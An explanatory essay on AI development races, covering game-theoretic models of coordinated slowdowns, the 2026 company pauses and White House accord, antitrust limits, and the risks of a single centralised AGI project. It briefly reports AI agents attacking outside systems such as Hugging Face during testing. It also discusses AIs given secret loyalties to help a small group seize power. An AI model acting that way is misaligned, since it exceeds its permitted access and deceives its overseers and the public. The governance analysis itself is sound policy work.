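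A company may still prefer not to disclose an incident. Suppose disclosure costs it 3 in lost customers and legal trouble but saves each of four rivals 2 by helping them avoid the same mistake. The five companies together gain 5, but the one that discloses loses 3. If the savings also make its rivals stronger competitors, the company has even less reason to disclose.

In the earlier example with ten attempts, each additional month the developers take to remove the flaw also raises the chance of a catastrophe by about 0.8 percentage points, whether they spend it on the repair or don't yet know about the failure. The outside evaluators with employee-level access that Amodei proposed in November could shorten this delay if they are allowed to tell other developers what they find.

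## Can rivals slow down together without merging?

A developer that learns of a danger in time to stop may continue anyway because it expects its rivals to continue. Developers can sometimes avoid this without merging. How hard this is depends on what each would do if it knew the others were holding back.

### Two games

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing, whatever the other does. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

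| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| A races | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B slows down, A gets 8 by racing and only 6 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 3 by racing and only 1 by slowing down. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 3, although each would get 6 if both slowed down.

In an assurance game, each company prefers restraint as long as the other restrains itself.

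| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| A races | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

The only change is that racing against a slow rival is now worth 5 instead of 8, perhaps because a company that races ahead risks disaster. It is now an equilibrium for both companies to slow down, but it is also one for both to race. A company that expects its rival to slow down with probability p can expect 5p + 1 from slowing down and 2p + 3 from racing, so it should slow down only if p is above two thirds. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth 5p + 3, which is always 2 more than slowing down.

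Companies in an assurance game mainly need good evidence that their rivals are holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, that evidence is useless unless somebody also punishes racing or rewards restraint.

Public statements don't clearly show which game the AI companies are in. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote both men and conclude that each firm would slow down if its rivals did. Taken literally, Hassabis's statement describes an assurance game. Amodei's preference fits either game, since both companies prefer a payoff of 6 to a payoff of 3 in both tables, but his concern about enforcement suggests a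 prisoner's dilemma.

Companies that meet repeatedly can sometimes escape a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose A and B choose again every quarter, and each slows down until it sees the other race, after which it races forever. A company that cheats gets a payoff of 8 a quarter until its rival notices and 3 a quarter from then on, while one that keeps its word gets 6 throughout. If each quarter counts for 10% less than the one before, a company gains by cheating only if its rival takes more than two years to notice.

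### How dangerous must the race be?

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can change their development speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. The hazard rate depends on how far the more advanced firm is above a rising safety threshold. A firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's.

They compare a racing strategy, in which a firm always goes at full speed, with a pacing strategy. Under pacing, a firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader may wait for it. Once the firms are level at the safety threshold, both advance only as fast as the threshold does.

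Suppose the threshold rises at half the firms' top speed. A year of full-speed work raises a firm's own profits by about 35% and cuts its rival's by about 18%, and both firms discount future profits at 12% a year. The hazard rate is constant above the threshold and zero at or below it. If both firms start at the threshold, the model gives the following results, with each firm's value measured in years of its initial profits.

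| Hazard rate above the threshold | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Chance of disaster in ten years of racing | Which strategies are equilibria? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 20.0 | 14.3 | 26% | Racing only |
| 10% a year | 8.3 | 14.3 | 63% | Racing or pacing |
| 20% a year | 4.5 | 14.3 | 86% | Pacing only |

At a hazard of 3% a year, neither firm wants to slow down, even if the other does. Both are better off racing, so this isn't a prisoner's dilemma. The hazard is low only compared with their profits. They accept a 26% chance of disaster within ten years because they count only the loss of their own business, and the public might see that risk very differently.

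At 10%, the firms are in something like an assurance game. Both prefer pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race regardless will race too, since slowing down would give it only a short period of safety and lose it the lead. At 20%, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. Even against a rival that always races, a leader at the threshold does better by holding back for a while, because there is no danger until somebody crosses the threshold.

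If g is the speed of the safety threshold as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, permanent pacing becomes possible once the hazard rate reaches

(1 − g)(α − β),

and permanent racing stops being an equilibrium when the hazard rate exceeds

(1 − g)α.

In the example, where α is 0.3 and β is 0.2, these limits are 5% and 15% a year. (When the hazard rises with the distance above the threshold, a single rate that gives racing the same value replaces the varying hazard.) If safety advanced at 80% of the firms' top speed instead of half, the limits would fall to 2% and 6%. Faster safety research makes restraint easier because a firm that keeps pace with it gives up less growth.

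The firms can also wait too long to pause. During a pause, their profits stop growing but the danger from their existing systems continues. At a hazard rate of 10%, two evenly matched firms in the example will pause only if safety can catch up within about 4.3 years. If catching up would take longer, the pacing strategy has them race.

### Hidden capabilities

Rivals usually see only the models a company has released, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms whose new work stays hidden for a fixed time. A firm that secretly speeds up can then build a lead before its rival responds, and keeps that lead afterwards.

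At a hazard rate of 6% in the example, pacing can last only if the delay is under about 17 months. At 10%, it can last with a delay of up to 7.7 years, because firms have much more to fear from the race that follows cheating. Above 15%, pacing can last with any delay, but both firms racing is still an equilibrium too. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to outside evaluators who work inside the company and track its research.

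This version of the model assumes that a system is dangerous only once the firm deploys it. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing. If hidden systems are dangerous too, a delay in discovering them does harm beyond the lost chance to respond.

Each firm supports pacing by threatening to race if its rival cheats, even though a race would endanger both firms and everyone else. In the model, the threat is credible because racing is the best reply to a rival that races forever. Real companies might try to renegotiate instead, and a rival that expected this would have less reason to keep to the slower pace.

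### Who stops first?

*Racing to Ruin* deals with firms that can't restart once they stop. The danger comes from advancing the technology, so it ends when both firms stop. If each firm immediately sees the other stop, neither advances past the point where it would stop if its rival had already stopped. If the news travels slowly enough, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain. When news travels faster, the firms can end up in a war of attrition, in which each holds out hoping the other will stop first. The firm that stops last has slightly better technology, but both remain in danger while they wait. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster news shortens this wait, because the advantage lasts only until the second firm learns that the first has stopped.

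However, faster news that a rival has stopped can do harm if the firms also doubt each other's good sense. In one example, taking the model's unit of time to be a year, racing leads to disaster after a year on average, and each firm sees only about an 8% chance that its rival is sensible enough to ever stop. If the news takes three years to arrive on average, both firms stopping at once is a possible equilibrium. If it takes one year, every equilibrium ends in disaster, because each firm prefers to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped. If it takes six months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a sensible rival will soon follow.

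Stopping first is so risky here because it is permanent. A company that can resume work if its rival doesn't stop too risks much less, which is a reason to try short, visible pauses before asking anyone to stop permanently.

### What is a month's delay worth?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the difference between racing and following a common rule. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies run separate projects, and each decides what share of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to customers. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, each company keeps its business,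 and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership worth half the industry's total value.

Companies that slow down have more time to learn about safety before their systems become very powerful. Gan measures the benefit as the reduction in cumulative hazard, meaning the hazard rate added up over the whole period. He then calculates how large this reduction must be before anyone accepts one more month of delay:

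- Under a common rule that maximises the companies' joint value, it must be at least 0.25%. This is the monthly discount rate, and waiting costs the companies nothing else.
- For three companies that decide separately, with a prize that doesn't depend on speed, it must be 0.75%. Each company causes a third of the danger, so its own delay removes only a third as much hazard as a delay by all three.
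- If arriving earlier improves the chance of winning the prize, it must be 8.3%. A month's delay now costs a company about 2.5% of its expected value in lost chances of winning, besides the 0.25%. Multiplying the total of 2.75% by three gives 8.3%.

The last requirement is 33 times as strict as the first. When the chance of catastrophe is 75%, a company would refuse to wait a month even if a month's wait by everyone would lower that chance to 73%.

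| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the takeoff period (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Three companies, prize doesn't reward speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 15 | 81% |

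Under the common rule, the companies almost stop capability research, yet the period lasts less than four times as long because Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months, so even a tiny share of it eventually amounts to a lot.

The 75% and the 18 months are inputs that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts. He also imposed the 50% research share, then chose how strongly the prize rewards speed so that three racing companies would choose that share. The model can therefore show only what a common rule might achieve if the scenario and the model's other assumptions were right, not that a real race would be that fast or that dangerous.

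Gan also tried a 25% chance of catastrophe, which the common rule lowers to 3.8%. That reduction of 21 percentage points is still large, but smaller than the earlier 69. If the chance is below about 12%, no prize would make companies spend exactly half their computing power on research, because discounting and ignoring other companies' losses would already make them spend more.

The benefit of delay depends on safety research. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start of the period would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. The AI Futures Project gave the 40% figure for a different policy, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, and Gan assumed it would also apply to a pause. If the companies learned nothing from safety research, delay would only lengthen their exposure to dangerous systems, and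 even the common rule would not slow them down.

It is also hard to say how much of the danger comes from the prize, because the prize multiplies the effect of a second cause, which is that companies don't count all the danger they create. If the prize stops rewarding speed first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that the common rule brings. If each company first counts all the danger it creates, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the reward for speed then accounts for only 39% of the improvement. Neither percentage is the true share, but their average is 65%, or 44% in the version that starts from a 25% risk.

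### More companies, or one careful one

In the main version of Gan's model, adding a company makes the others race harder, because each company then causes a smaller share of the danger and has more rivals to take the prize from. This happens even though he adjusts the hazard so that extra companies add no danger at a given speed. If each company instead brings its own fixed danger, companies may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rose in every case he calculated, from one company to five.

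One company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three cuts its capability research to the common rule's 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule would achieve. The gap is also large for a milder cut. The chance falls to 68% if one company cuts its capability research to 10%, and to 52% if all three do.

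Gan infers that a voluntary pledge to slow down would not last, because each company would gain by breaking it. This conclusion depends on his assumption that companies choose one research share for the whole period, so none can respond when a rival breaks its word. He acknowledges that companies might behave differently if they could react to one another. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can respond, and the fear of setting off a race can keep them to a voluntary arrangement. Whether a pledge can last without a law therefore depends mainly on how quickly rivals would notice a breach, and on whether companies would lose enough from a renewed race to keep their word.

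### Publishing everything

According to Gan, companies would also slow to the pace of the common rule, without anyone setting a speed limit, if they all published every capability finding immediately. No company could then get ahead, so hurrying would not improve its chance of winning the prize. Each company's research would also advance everyone's systems equally, so each company would face the full effect of its own work on the shared danger.

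This works only if companies publish all their findings immediately. A company that publishes six months late has a six-month head start, and one that keeps its best ideas private has a reason to race on those. Gan leaves out that published findings also reach foreign rivals.

Published results can reach new actors, whereas the model assumes a fixed number of companies. Someone who has spent nothing on research could start from the published frontier, and might have no valuable business to lose in a catastrophe. Publication could therefore make existing companies more cautious but still increase the overall danger, because more actors would try to develop the technology. Embedded evaluators avoid part of this problem because they can tell rivals how much progress a company has made without revealing its methods.

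### Sharing with a rival that stays out

A leader can also share knowledge with one rival if that rival agrees to stay out of the race. Stafford and Trager propose such a pact between two countries developing AI in a preliminary draft, *The IAEA Solution* (2022). In their model, each country can pay for research, which sometimes produces a useful discovery and sometimes causes a failure that harms both. At some unknown point, a discovery leads to transformative AI, which brings a lasting benefit to the country that gets there first and a lasting loss to the other.

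Under the pact, only the leader does research. Whenever it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the distance between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts its own research, both go back to racing. The laggard gets useful technology that the leader has already tested, without paying for the research. The leader no longer fears losing the race. Both suffer fewer failures because only one of them is experimenting.

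When transformative AI matters a great deal and ordinary AI is also fairly valuable, the pact can require a gap that is neither too small nor too large. In one numerical example, it works only if the laggard is two discoveries behind. A laggard that is one discovery behind would rather try to win. If it is three or more behind, the leader has so little to fear that it stops sharing. If losing the race is much less damaging, the pact fails whatever the gap, because the leader no longer minds a race enough to share.

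Paying a rival to stay out of the race sometimes works less well than sharing knowledge with it. If the leader pays the laggard to stay out, the gap between them grows until the laggard is no longer a threat and the leader can stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will refuse the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a lasting reason to keep its promise. In other cases, payments work and sharing does not. Payments can also work when discoveries are rare, because the gap then grows so slowly that the leader would keep paying for a very long time.

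Stafford and Trager find that the pact can survive even if one side can't see what the other is doing. A laggard may have little to gain from secret research if transformative AI is probably far off, or if failures are frequent and costly. If the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can promise to share one at fixed intervals. That arrangement is more fragile, because the laggard can't tell whether a leader that shares nothing is cheating or has nothing new to share.

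Their historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union at first agreed only to ban the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without such weapons, several of which could have built them within a decade, objected that they were getting nothing in return. The final treaty promised them help with civilian nuclear technology, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checked that they were not building bombs. About 40 countries could develop nuclear weapons, and nine have them.

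It is hard to say how much of this is due to sharing, because alliances also protected many countries that might otherwise have wanted a bomb. Some research finds that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, although joining the treaty made them less likely to start a weapons programme. One historian denies that the treaty was a bargain of this kind, partly because the United States also shared nuclear technology with countries outside it.

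A similar pact between AI companies would face two further difficulties. If the leading companies are very close together, each may refuse to stay out because it still hopes to win. If there are many of them, a pact between two would not restrain the rest.

### Pauses and promises in 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work after their agents attacked outside systems during tests. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI also paused the training of its latest models, and the Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when it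 was confident in its additional safeguards.

These pauses show that a company will sometimes stop when its own systems misbehave. They are weak evidence that rivals can slow down together, because each company was dealing with its own failures and most of the paused work was due to restart within weeks. In Gan's terms, the pauses are closer to one company's restraint than to a common rule.

The employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier*, which had 1,386 signatures by September according to Fudenberg and Koh, asked for tools that would make slowing down possible. That request therefore fits an assurance game, in which companies would hold back if they could check on one another. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk of xAI soon voiced support for Amodei's September essay.

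A commitment to admit evaluators is more informative than support for an idea, which a company can easily give. In September, the news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had promised to admit embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and that Altman had pledged OpenAI would match this. Judging by the models, this is a sensible place to start, because evaluators can shorten the time during which a company could speed up unnoticed. But they help rivals trust each other only if the rivals learn what the evaluators have found. An evaluator who reports only to the company they inspect may make that company safer, but gives its competitors no reason to slow down.

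On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the US president. Gan summarises the four layers of protection that each company is to set up:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended;
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
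- an independent board committee that oversees the results.

The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it does not slow the race. It could still reduce the danger by getting companies to work harder on safety. If every company spent 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the model's chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. The drop would be larger if companies did not respond by racing faster, raising capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, the chance of catastrophe would be 4%.

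Gan doesn't measure how well the audits would work, so these figures are not a forecast of what the accord will achieve. The companies also don't have to publish the audit results. If they shared the results with one another, the accord could help restrain them even without a speed limit, because each company could see whether its rivals were racing.

The legislation that Amodei outlined in November is closer to a common rule, but it would limit specific dangerous steps rather than the share of computing power that companies spend on research. Gan's result for a delay of at most 12 months gives some idea of what a moderate rule could do. That delay would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%, compared with 6% if the delay had no limit.

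### Antitrust law

Agreements between competitors can break antitrust law, which is meant to stop companies from colluding at their customers' expense. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists four possible problems with cooperation between AI companies: restricting output, fixing prices, dividing up the market and exchanging sensitive business information.

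The antitrust risk depends on the kind of cooperation. Testing each other's models or sharing accident reports need not affect what customers can buy. An agreement to pause development when a model crosses a danger threshold is harder to defend, because it delays products. Suppose two companies are each about to release a better model that would force both to cut their prices. If they agree to wait six months, they can keep charging the old prices whether or not the wait makes anything safer, so customers and courts would have trouble telling whether the agreement was a safety measure or a cartel.

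Felstead argues that the possibility of a lawsuit can discourage companies from useful cooperation, even if they would win. In 2024 Anthropic asked regulators to explain what kinds of safety coordination the law allows. American antitrust agencies had published general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2000, but they withdrew them in 2024. AI companies already exchange some safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, though outsiders know little about how the exchange works. The forum is an industry non-profit whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

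Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, American authorities judge qualifying research ventures and standard-setting by a "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition instead of treating such work as automatically illegal. Gan thinks his results support treating agreements on safety and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output. But he accepts that his model can't prove an exemption harmless, because it leaves out prices and customers' choices. He also cites a law firm's warning that the accord may raise antitrust concerns because its signatories are to meet regularly to set standards.

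The danger of a cartel is smaller if an outside party decides when the companies pause and for how long. An independent evaluator could apply a threshold fixed in advance, so the companies would not need to discuss prices or release dates with one another. A speed limit set by law would not depend on an agreement between competitors, although the companies could still lobby for a limit that suits them.

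### Does pacing protect the leaders?

Critics such as Horowitz and the writer Cory Doctorow fear that government intervention would mainly protect established companies and their profits. The models give this concern some support. In both simple games, companies earn more when everyone slows down, so their support for a common rule would not show that they were acting in the public interest. In Gan's main version, keeping a fourth company out also makes the race safer, which established companies could use as an argument for excluding new competitors.

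But by his figures, limiting speed reduces risk far more than keeping competitors out. Going from three racing companies to two lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53%, while a common rule limiting the speed of all three lowers it to 6%. A government that believed these numbers would have good reason to restrain every company and little reason to choose which ones may compete.

Who gains from a slowdown depends on its rules. If every company has to freeze its current capabilities, the leader keeps its lead during the freeze. Under the pacing strategy in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the leader instead holds back until its rival, still going at full speed, catches up. A limit that applied only at the frontier would work similarly, because smaller companies could continue to develop less powerful models and catch up. The leaders would lose part of their advantage, so this rule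 would be much less attractive to a company that only wants protection from competition.

Letting others catch up makes a frontier limit harder to maintain, because every company that reaches the frontier must comply and be monitored by the others. The leaders may also refuse to wait if they expect the newcomers to ignore the limit. A limit that is fair to newcomers therefore has to bind them as soon as they reach the frontier, and evaluators have to be inside their offices by then.

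## What risks does a single project bring?

If one organisation did all the work, slowing down would be much easier because rivals wouldn't have to agree to do it together. But governments may also create such an organisation to go faster. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*).

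Hadshar and Davidson's note for Forethought considers how merging the Western AGI companies would affect racing, information security and the concentration of power.

### One Western project or several

Merged companies would have no reason to race each other. Hadshar and Davidson think this benefit could be small, because the alternative might be several well-regulated companies rather than an uncontrolled race.

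Merging the American projects into one could lengthen or shorten the country's lead over China. The size of that lead matters a great deal, because a country that is far ahead can pause when the work becomes dangerous without being overtaken. Suppose the United States would reach AGI in 36 months and China in 48. If the merged project pooled the companies' computing power and needed only 30 months, the lead would grow from 12 months to 18. But if China responded by merging its own projects and needed only 40 months, the lead would shrink to 10, and everyone would have less time to prepare. Bureaucracy might also slow the merged project. And a government that had merged the companies to beat China could find it politically hard to pause, however long its lead.

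Information security matters because a thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without having to train it. A single project would give thieves fewer security systems to attack, and the government would probably help protect it. But other weak points, such as employees and buildings, increase with total size, so a project much larger than all the companies together could be easier to break into. It would also be a more attractive target, and attackers might strike before its defences were ready. Hadshar and Davidson think a merger is more likely to stop less capable thieves than China. They also expect the government could provide or require strong security at several companies.

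They guess that centralisation is probably harmful on balance, mainly because it concentrates power, but they are very uncertain. They are more confident that nobody should be sure a merger would be good. They also think that how good a version of either arrangement we get matters more than the number of projects.

The guess depends a lot on how dangerous AI is. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Suppose a merger removes a quarter of that risk but adds five percentage points to the chance of a permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. If the risk from AI is 8%, the merger removes two points and adds five. If the risk is 40%, it removes ten, and at the 75% in Gan's model it removes almost nineteen. Two people who agree on a merger's effects could therefore disagree about whether to merge because they estimate the risk from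 AI differently.

The guess also assumes that governments can curb a race between several companies. Hadshar and Davidson thought this was feasible but listed it among the things they could be wrong about, and Davidson later became more worried about racing. The voluntary White House accord does little to support their assumption.

### Seizure and abuse of power

Someone who wants to seize power today needs many soldiers and officials to obey. If AI could do most of their work, a small group that controlled the only advanced system might need very few of them.

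Hadshar and Davidson worry in particular about secret loyalties, where somebody trains an AI to serve one person or group while it appears to serve everyone. With several projects, more independent experts can detect this. A single project could also keep its best systems to itself, because no competitor would be selling better ones. And it would work so closely with the government that neither could easily restrain the other.

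The danger exists even if the project's first leaders are decent. Most people behave well partly because they depend on others who can criticise them, refuse to help them or remove them from office. Leaders who no longer need anyone's cooperation lose that restraint. The project would also attract people who want power, and the essay *Multipolar AI is Underrated* warns that the contest to control it would favour the most ruthless of them. Even kind leaders would leave everyone else at their mercy. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people in that position are unfree however well their rulers treat them.

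Supporters of a single project can reply that competition may also concentrate power. If AI speeds up its own development, the leading company could get so far ahead that its rivals no longer matter, and its chief executive might answer to fewer people than the head of a public programme would. Hadshar and Davidson share this concern but think governments could deal with it without a merger. For example, governments could make the leader offer cheap access to models almost as good as its best, or sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much computing power.

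A single project could have safeguards too, such as laws that forbid it to lobby politicians or invest in the media and that let many companies sell access to its models. But a project without competitors could abandon these policies without losing customers, whereas a company with rivals would lose customers if it withheld its best models. Hadshar and Davidson have seen no plan strong enough to bind a project that has become more powerful than its supervisors.

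### One mistaken plan

If a single project follows a bad plan, it has no competitor to show that another plan works better. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that large institutions tend to stagnate, and that one organisation usually spends less on red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) than a whole industry does.

A single project can, however, employ people who disagree. The Manhattan Project pursued several methods of producing bomb material at once, and its own physicists raised and examined the possibility that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

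*Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes a 1942 meeting in Berkeley where Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. If fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, estimated that the chance was very low. Oppenheimer consulted Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, and they concluded that they needed more experiments to rule out such a reaction.

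When the project tested the first bomb in July 1945, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the case that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere rested on theory. The following year, Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin calculated a "safety factor" in a secret report. This was the rate at which the heated air would lose energy through radiation divided by the rate at which fusion would produce it. The reaction dies out as long as this factor stays above 1. They found that it always did, though the margin narrowed at very high temperatures, and they made an exception for bombs far more powerful than those then planned. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge used a new accelerator to measure the reaction rates and found that fusion was even less likely than Teller's group had assumed.

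Compton's figure of three in a million is misleading. Bethe later wrote that ignition was never a matter of probabilities and was "simply impossible", according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Nautilus reports that he had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations and said in 1982 that he had not believed in the danger "from the first minute".

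In this case, one member of the project correctly corrected another. But the people judging the danger were also building the bomb, and they tested it without the experiments that Oppenheimer and Compton had wanted. They had no American competitor, but had worked for years in fear of a German bomb. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the test went ahead in July, while the war with Japan continued. People working on a single project can therefore still feel that they are in a race, and may carry on after the rival they feared has gone.

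A second group of physicists with access to the calculations, and no bomb of their own to finish, would have been more useful for checking whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere than a second American bomb project. A second project would not have helped much, because if the atmosphere could have burned, its bomb could have ignited it too.

### Faults that secrecy hides

Secrecy makes theft harder, but it also leaves fewer people who can find mistakes. According to Wiescher and Langanke, the Oak Ridge physicist Alexander Zucker recalled that, for security reasons, nobody directly told the experimenters why the data mattered. That seems to have done no harm, since they got the measurements right.

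The Soviet RBMK reactor, the type that exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986, is a much worse case. The Soviet Union also built reactors of another type, and one ministry was responsible for the RBMK's design while another ran the plants, so it was not a single project in every respect. But until 1984 the committee that supervised nuclear safety was part of the ministry responsible for the design. The IAEA report *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7, includes a Soviet commission's account of what the designers knew and what they told the operators.

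In November 1975 the first RBMK unit, near Leningrad, had an accident that released radioactivity. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect. According to the Soviet commission, the experts who studied the accident understood that the design was at fault, and in 1976 one institute called for a faster emergency shutdown system. Nobody told the people in charge of RBMK plants the real causes, and the staff at Chernobyl did not know them in 1986.

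Engineers found another fault in late 1983, during start-up tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania and at the Chernobyl unit that later exploded. Operators shut down an RBMK by lowering neutron-absorbing rods into its core. A length of graphite hung below each rod, with water beneath it. As a fully raised rod began to descend, the graphite displaced this water. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so the reaction in the lower part of the core could speed up before it slowed down. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in. The reactor was also unstable in some conditions, because more steam in the cooling water raised the power, which produced more steam.

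This time the chief designer did inform the other RBMK plants. He said he would change the design but did not. He also recommended a limit on how many rods operators could raise completely, but the plants' operating instructions never included it. The IAEA concludes that the matter was apparently forgotten.

The operators at Chernobyl knew they had to keep the equivalent of at least 15 control rods in the core. They thought this was to balance the power across the reactor, and did not know that the emergency shutdown also depended on it. On 26 April 1986 they ran a test with fewer than 15. The IAEA thinks lowering the rods in the emergency shutdown probably made a decisive contribution to the explosion, though it can't be certain what started the surge in power.

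At a meeting in Vienna that August, Soviet experts blamed the operators and did not mention the fault in the rods. The IAEA's first report adopted much of this account, and so did many Western nuclear professionals, according to Nuclear Engineering International. But some analysts could not reproduce the surge from the Soviet figures and looked for another cause. Western analysts were apparently the first to suggest publicly that the rods had contributed to the surge, and Soviet experts confirmed it in 1987. Within six or seven weeks of the accident, the Soviet authorities had announced a list of repairs to the other RBMK reactors. Engineers had proposed many of these repairs years earlier.

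The IAEA still criticises the operators, especially for changing the test procedure on the spot. Anatoly Dyatlov, a former deputy chief engineer at the plant, objected to parts of this criticism in Nuclear Engineering International. He argued that it would have been better if the reactor had met its own design standards.

Secrecy explains the failure after 1975 better than the one after 1983. By 1983 the plants had received a warning, but nobody independent of the designers made them act on it. Private companies hide faults too, so Chernobyl is stronger evidence for independent regulators than for competing developers. American nuclear plants had many owners but one national regulator. The IAEA credits the United States with far-reaching changes after the Three Mile Island accident. The Soviet Union did not act on the accident's lessons.

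A secret project can reduce this danger by admitting outside inspectors, but only if they can stop the work or someone who can stop it is required to respond to them.

### A foreign rival that speeds up

A national project may frighten other countries into hurrying. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing might make sense for a country that was certain its opponent would race, but they think that assumption is implausible. A country's own behaviour affects what its opponent does. They also warn that governments that believe AGI would let its owner dominate everyone else have a reason to go to war to stop a rival from getting it. A single project might increase that temptation, because an enemy could hope to end the whole effort with one attack.

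The hydrogen bomb may be a precedent. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), American tests pushed other nuclear powers to develop the weapon and gave them essential information about how to build it. Some people had feared that the Soviet Union would learn a lot from the fallout of the 1952 Mike test, and according to the article, that fear was well founded. It is harder to know how much the American tests sped up the Soviet bomb.

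The danger is smaller if the rival is already going as fast as it can. Hadshar and Davidson accept that China might lack the computing power to respond, in which case a merger could lengthen the American lead and leave more time for caution. Development by several private companies can also alarm a foreign government, especially one that expects the American military to use whatever the companies build. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument is strongest against a project meant to win a race. A project meant to be careful might provoke less fear, but foreign governments would need a way to check that it was careful.

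### Designs in between

Some arrangements centralise only part of the work or divide control over it.

| Design | Who can stop the work? | Who checks that authority? | Which dangers remain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several companies under one safety authority | The authority, by refusing permission to train a model | Courts, legislators and the companies | One mistaken safety rule for everyone; a foreign rival may speed up |
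| International consortium | The member governments, by vote or by withholding chips | The members check one another | All four, though abuse by one country is harder |
| Cautious public project beside private ones | The government for its own project, each company for its own | Legislators, who can compare the project with the companies | Hidden faults in any project; a foreign rival may speed up; abuse of power if one project gets far ahead |

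Hadshar and Davidson suggest a version of the first design, in which companies need a central body's approval before they train a significantly more capable AI. The legislation that Amodei outlined would also let regulators block training. Companies would still try different approaches, so one could show that another's plan was mistaken. Officials could abuse their authority by favouring some companies, but they would not control an advanced AI that they could use to seize power. If companies can challenge a refusal in court, the training should stop while the judges decide, because stopping it a year later may be useless.

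The authority also needs experts who don't depend on the companies for information. Otherwise it could approve a dangerous model because the developer had not told it about an earlier failure.

An international consortium would have a commercial precedent in Intelsat, an international organisation founded to own a global satellite communications system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) presents it as a neglected alternative to the Manhattan Project and CERN as a model, because people will probably use AGI mainly for commercial purposes. According to the paper, the United States and its allies both gained more from Intelsat than they would have if the United States had acted alone.

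MacAskill (2026) developed the idea in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, which he shared as work in progress. A small group of democratic countries would found the project and ban the most advanced AI training outside it. The United States would hold 52% of the voting shares, and the countries would divide control over the chips and model weights. MacAskill thinks most of the benefit would come from giving the project a monopoly on AGI while making it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship.

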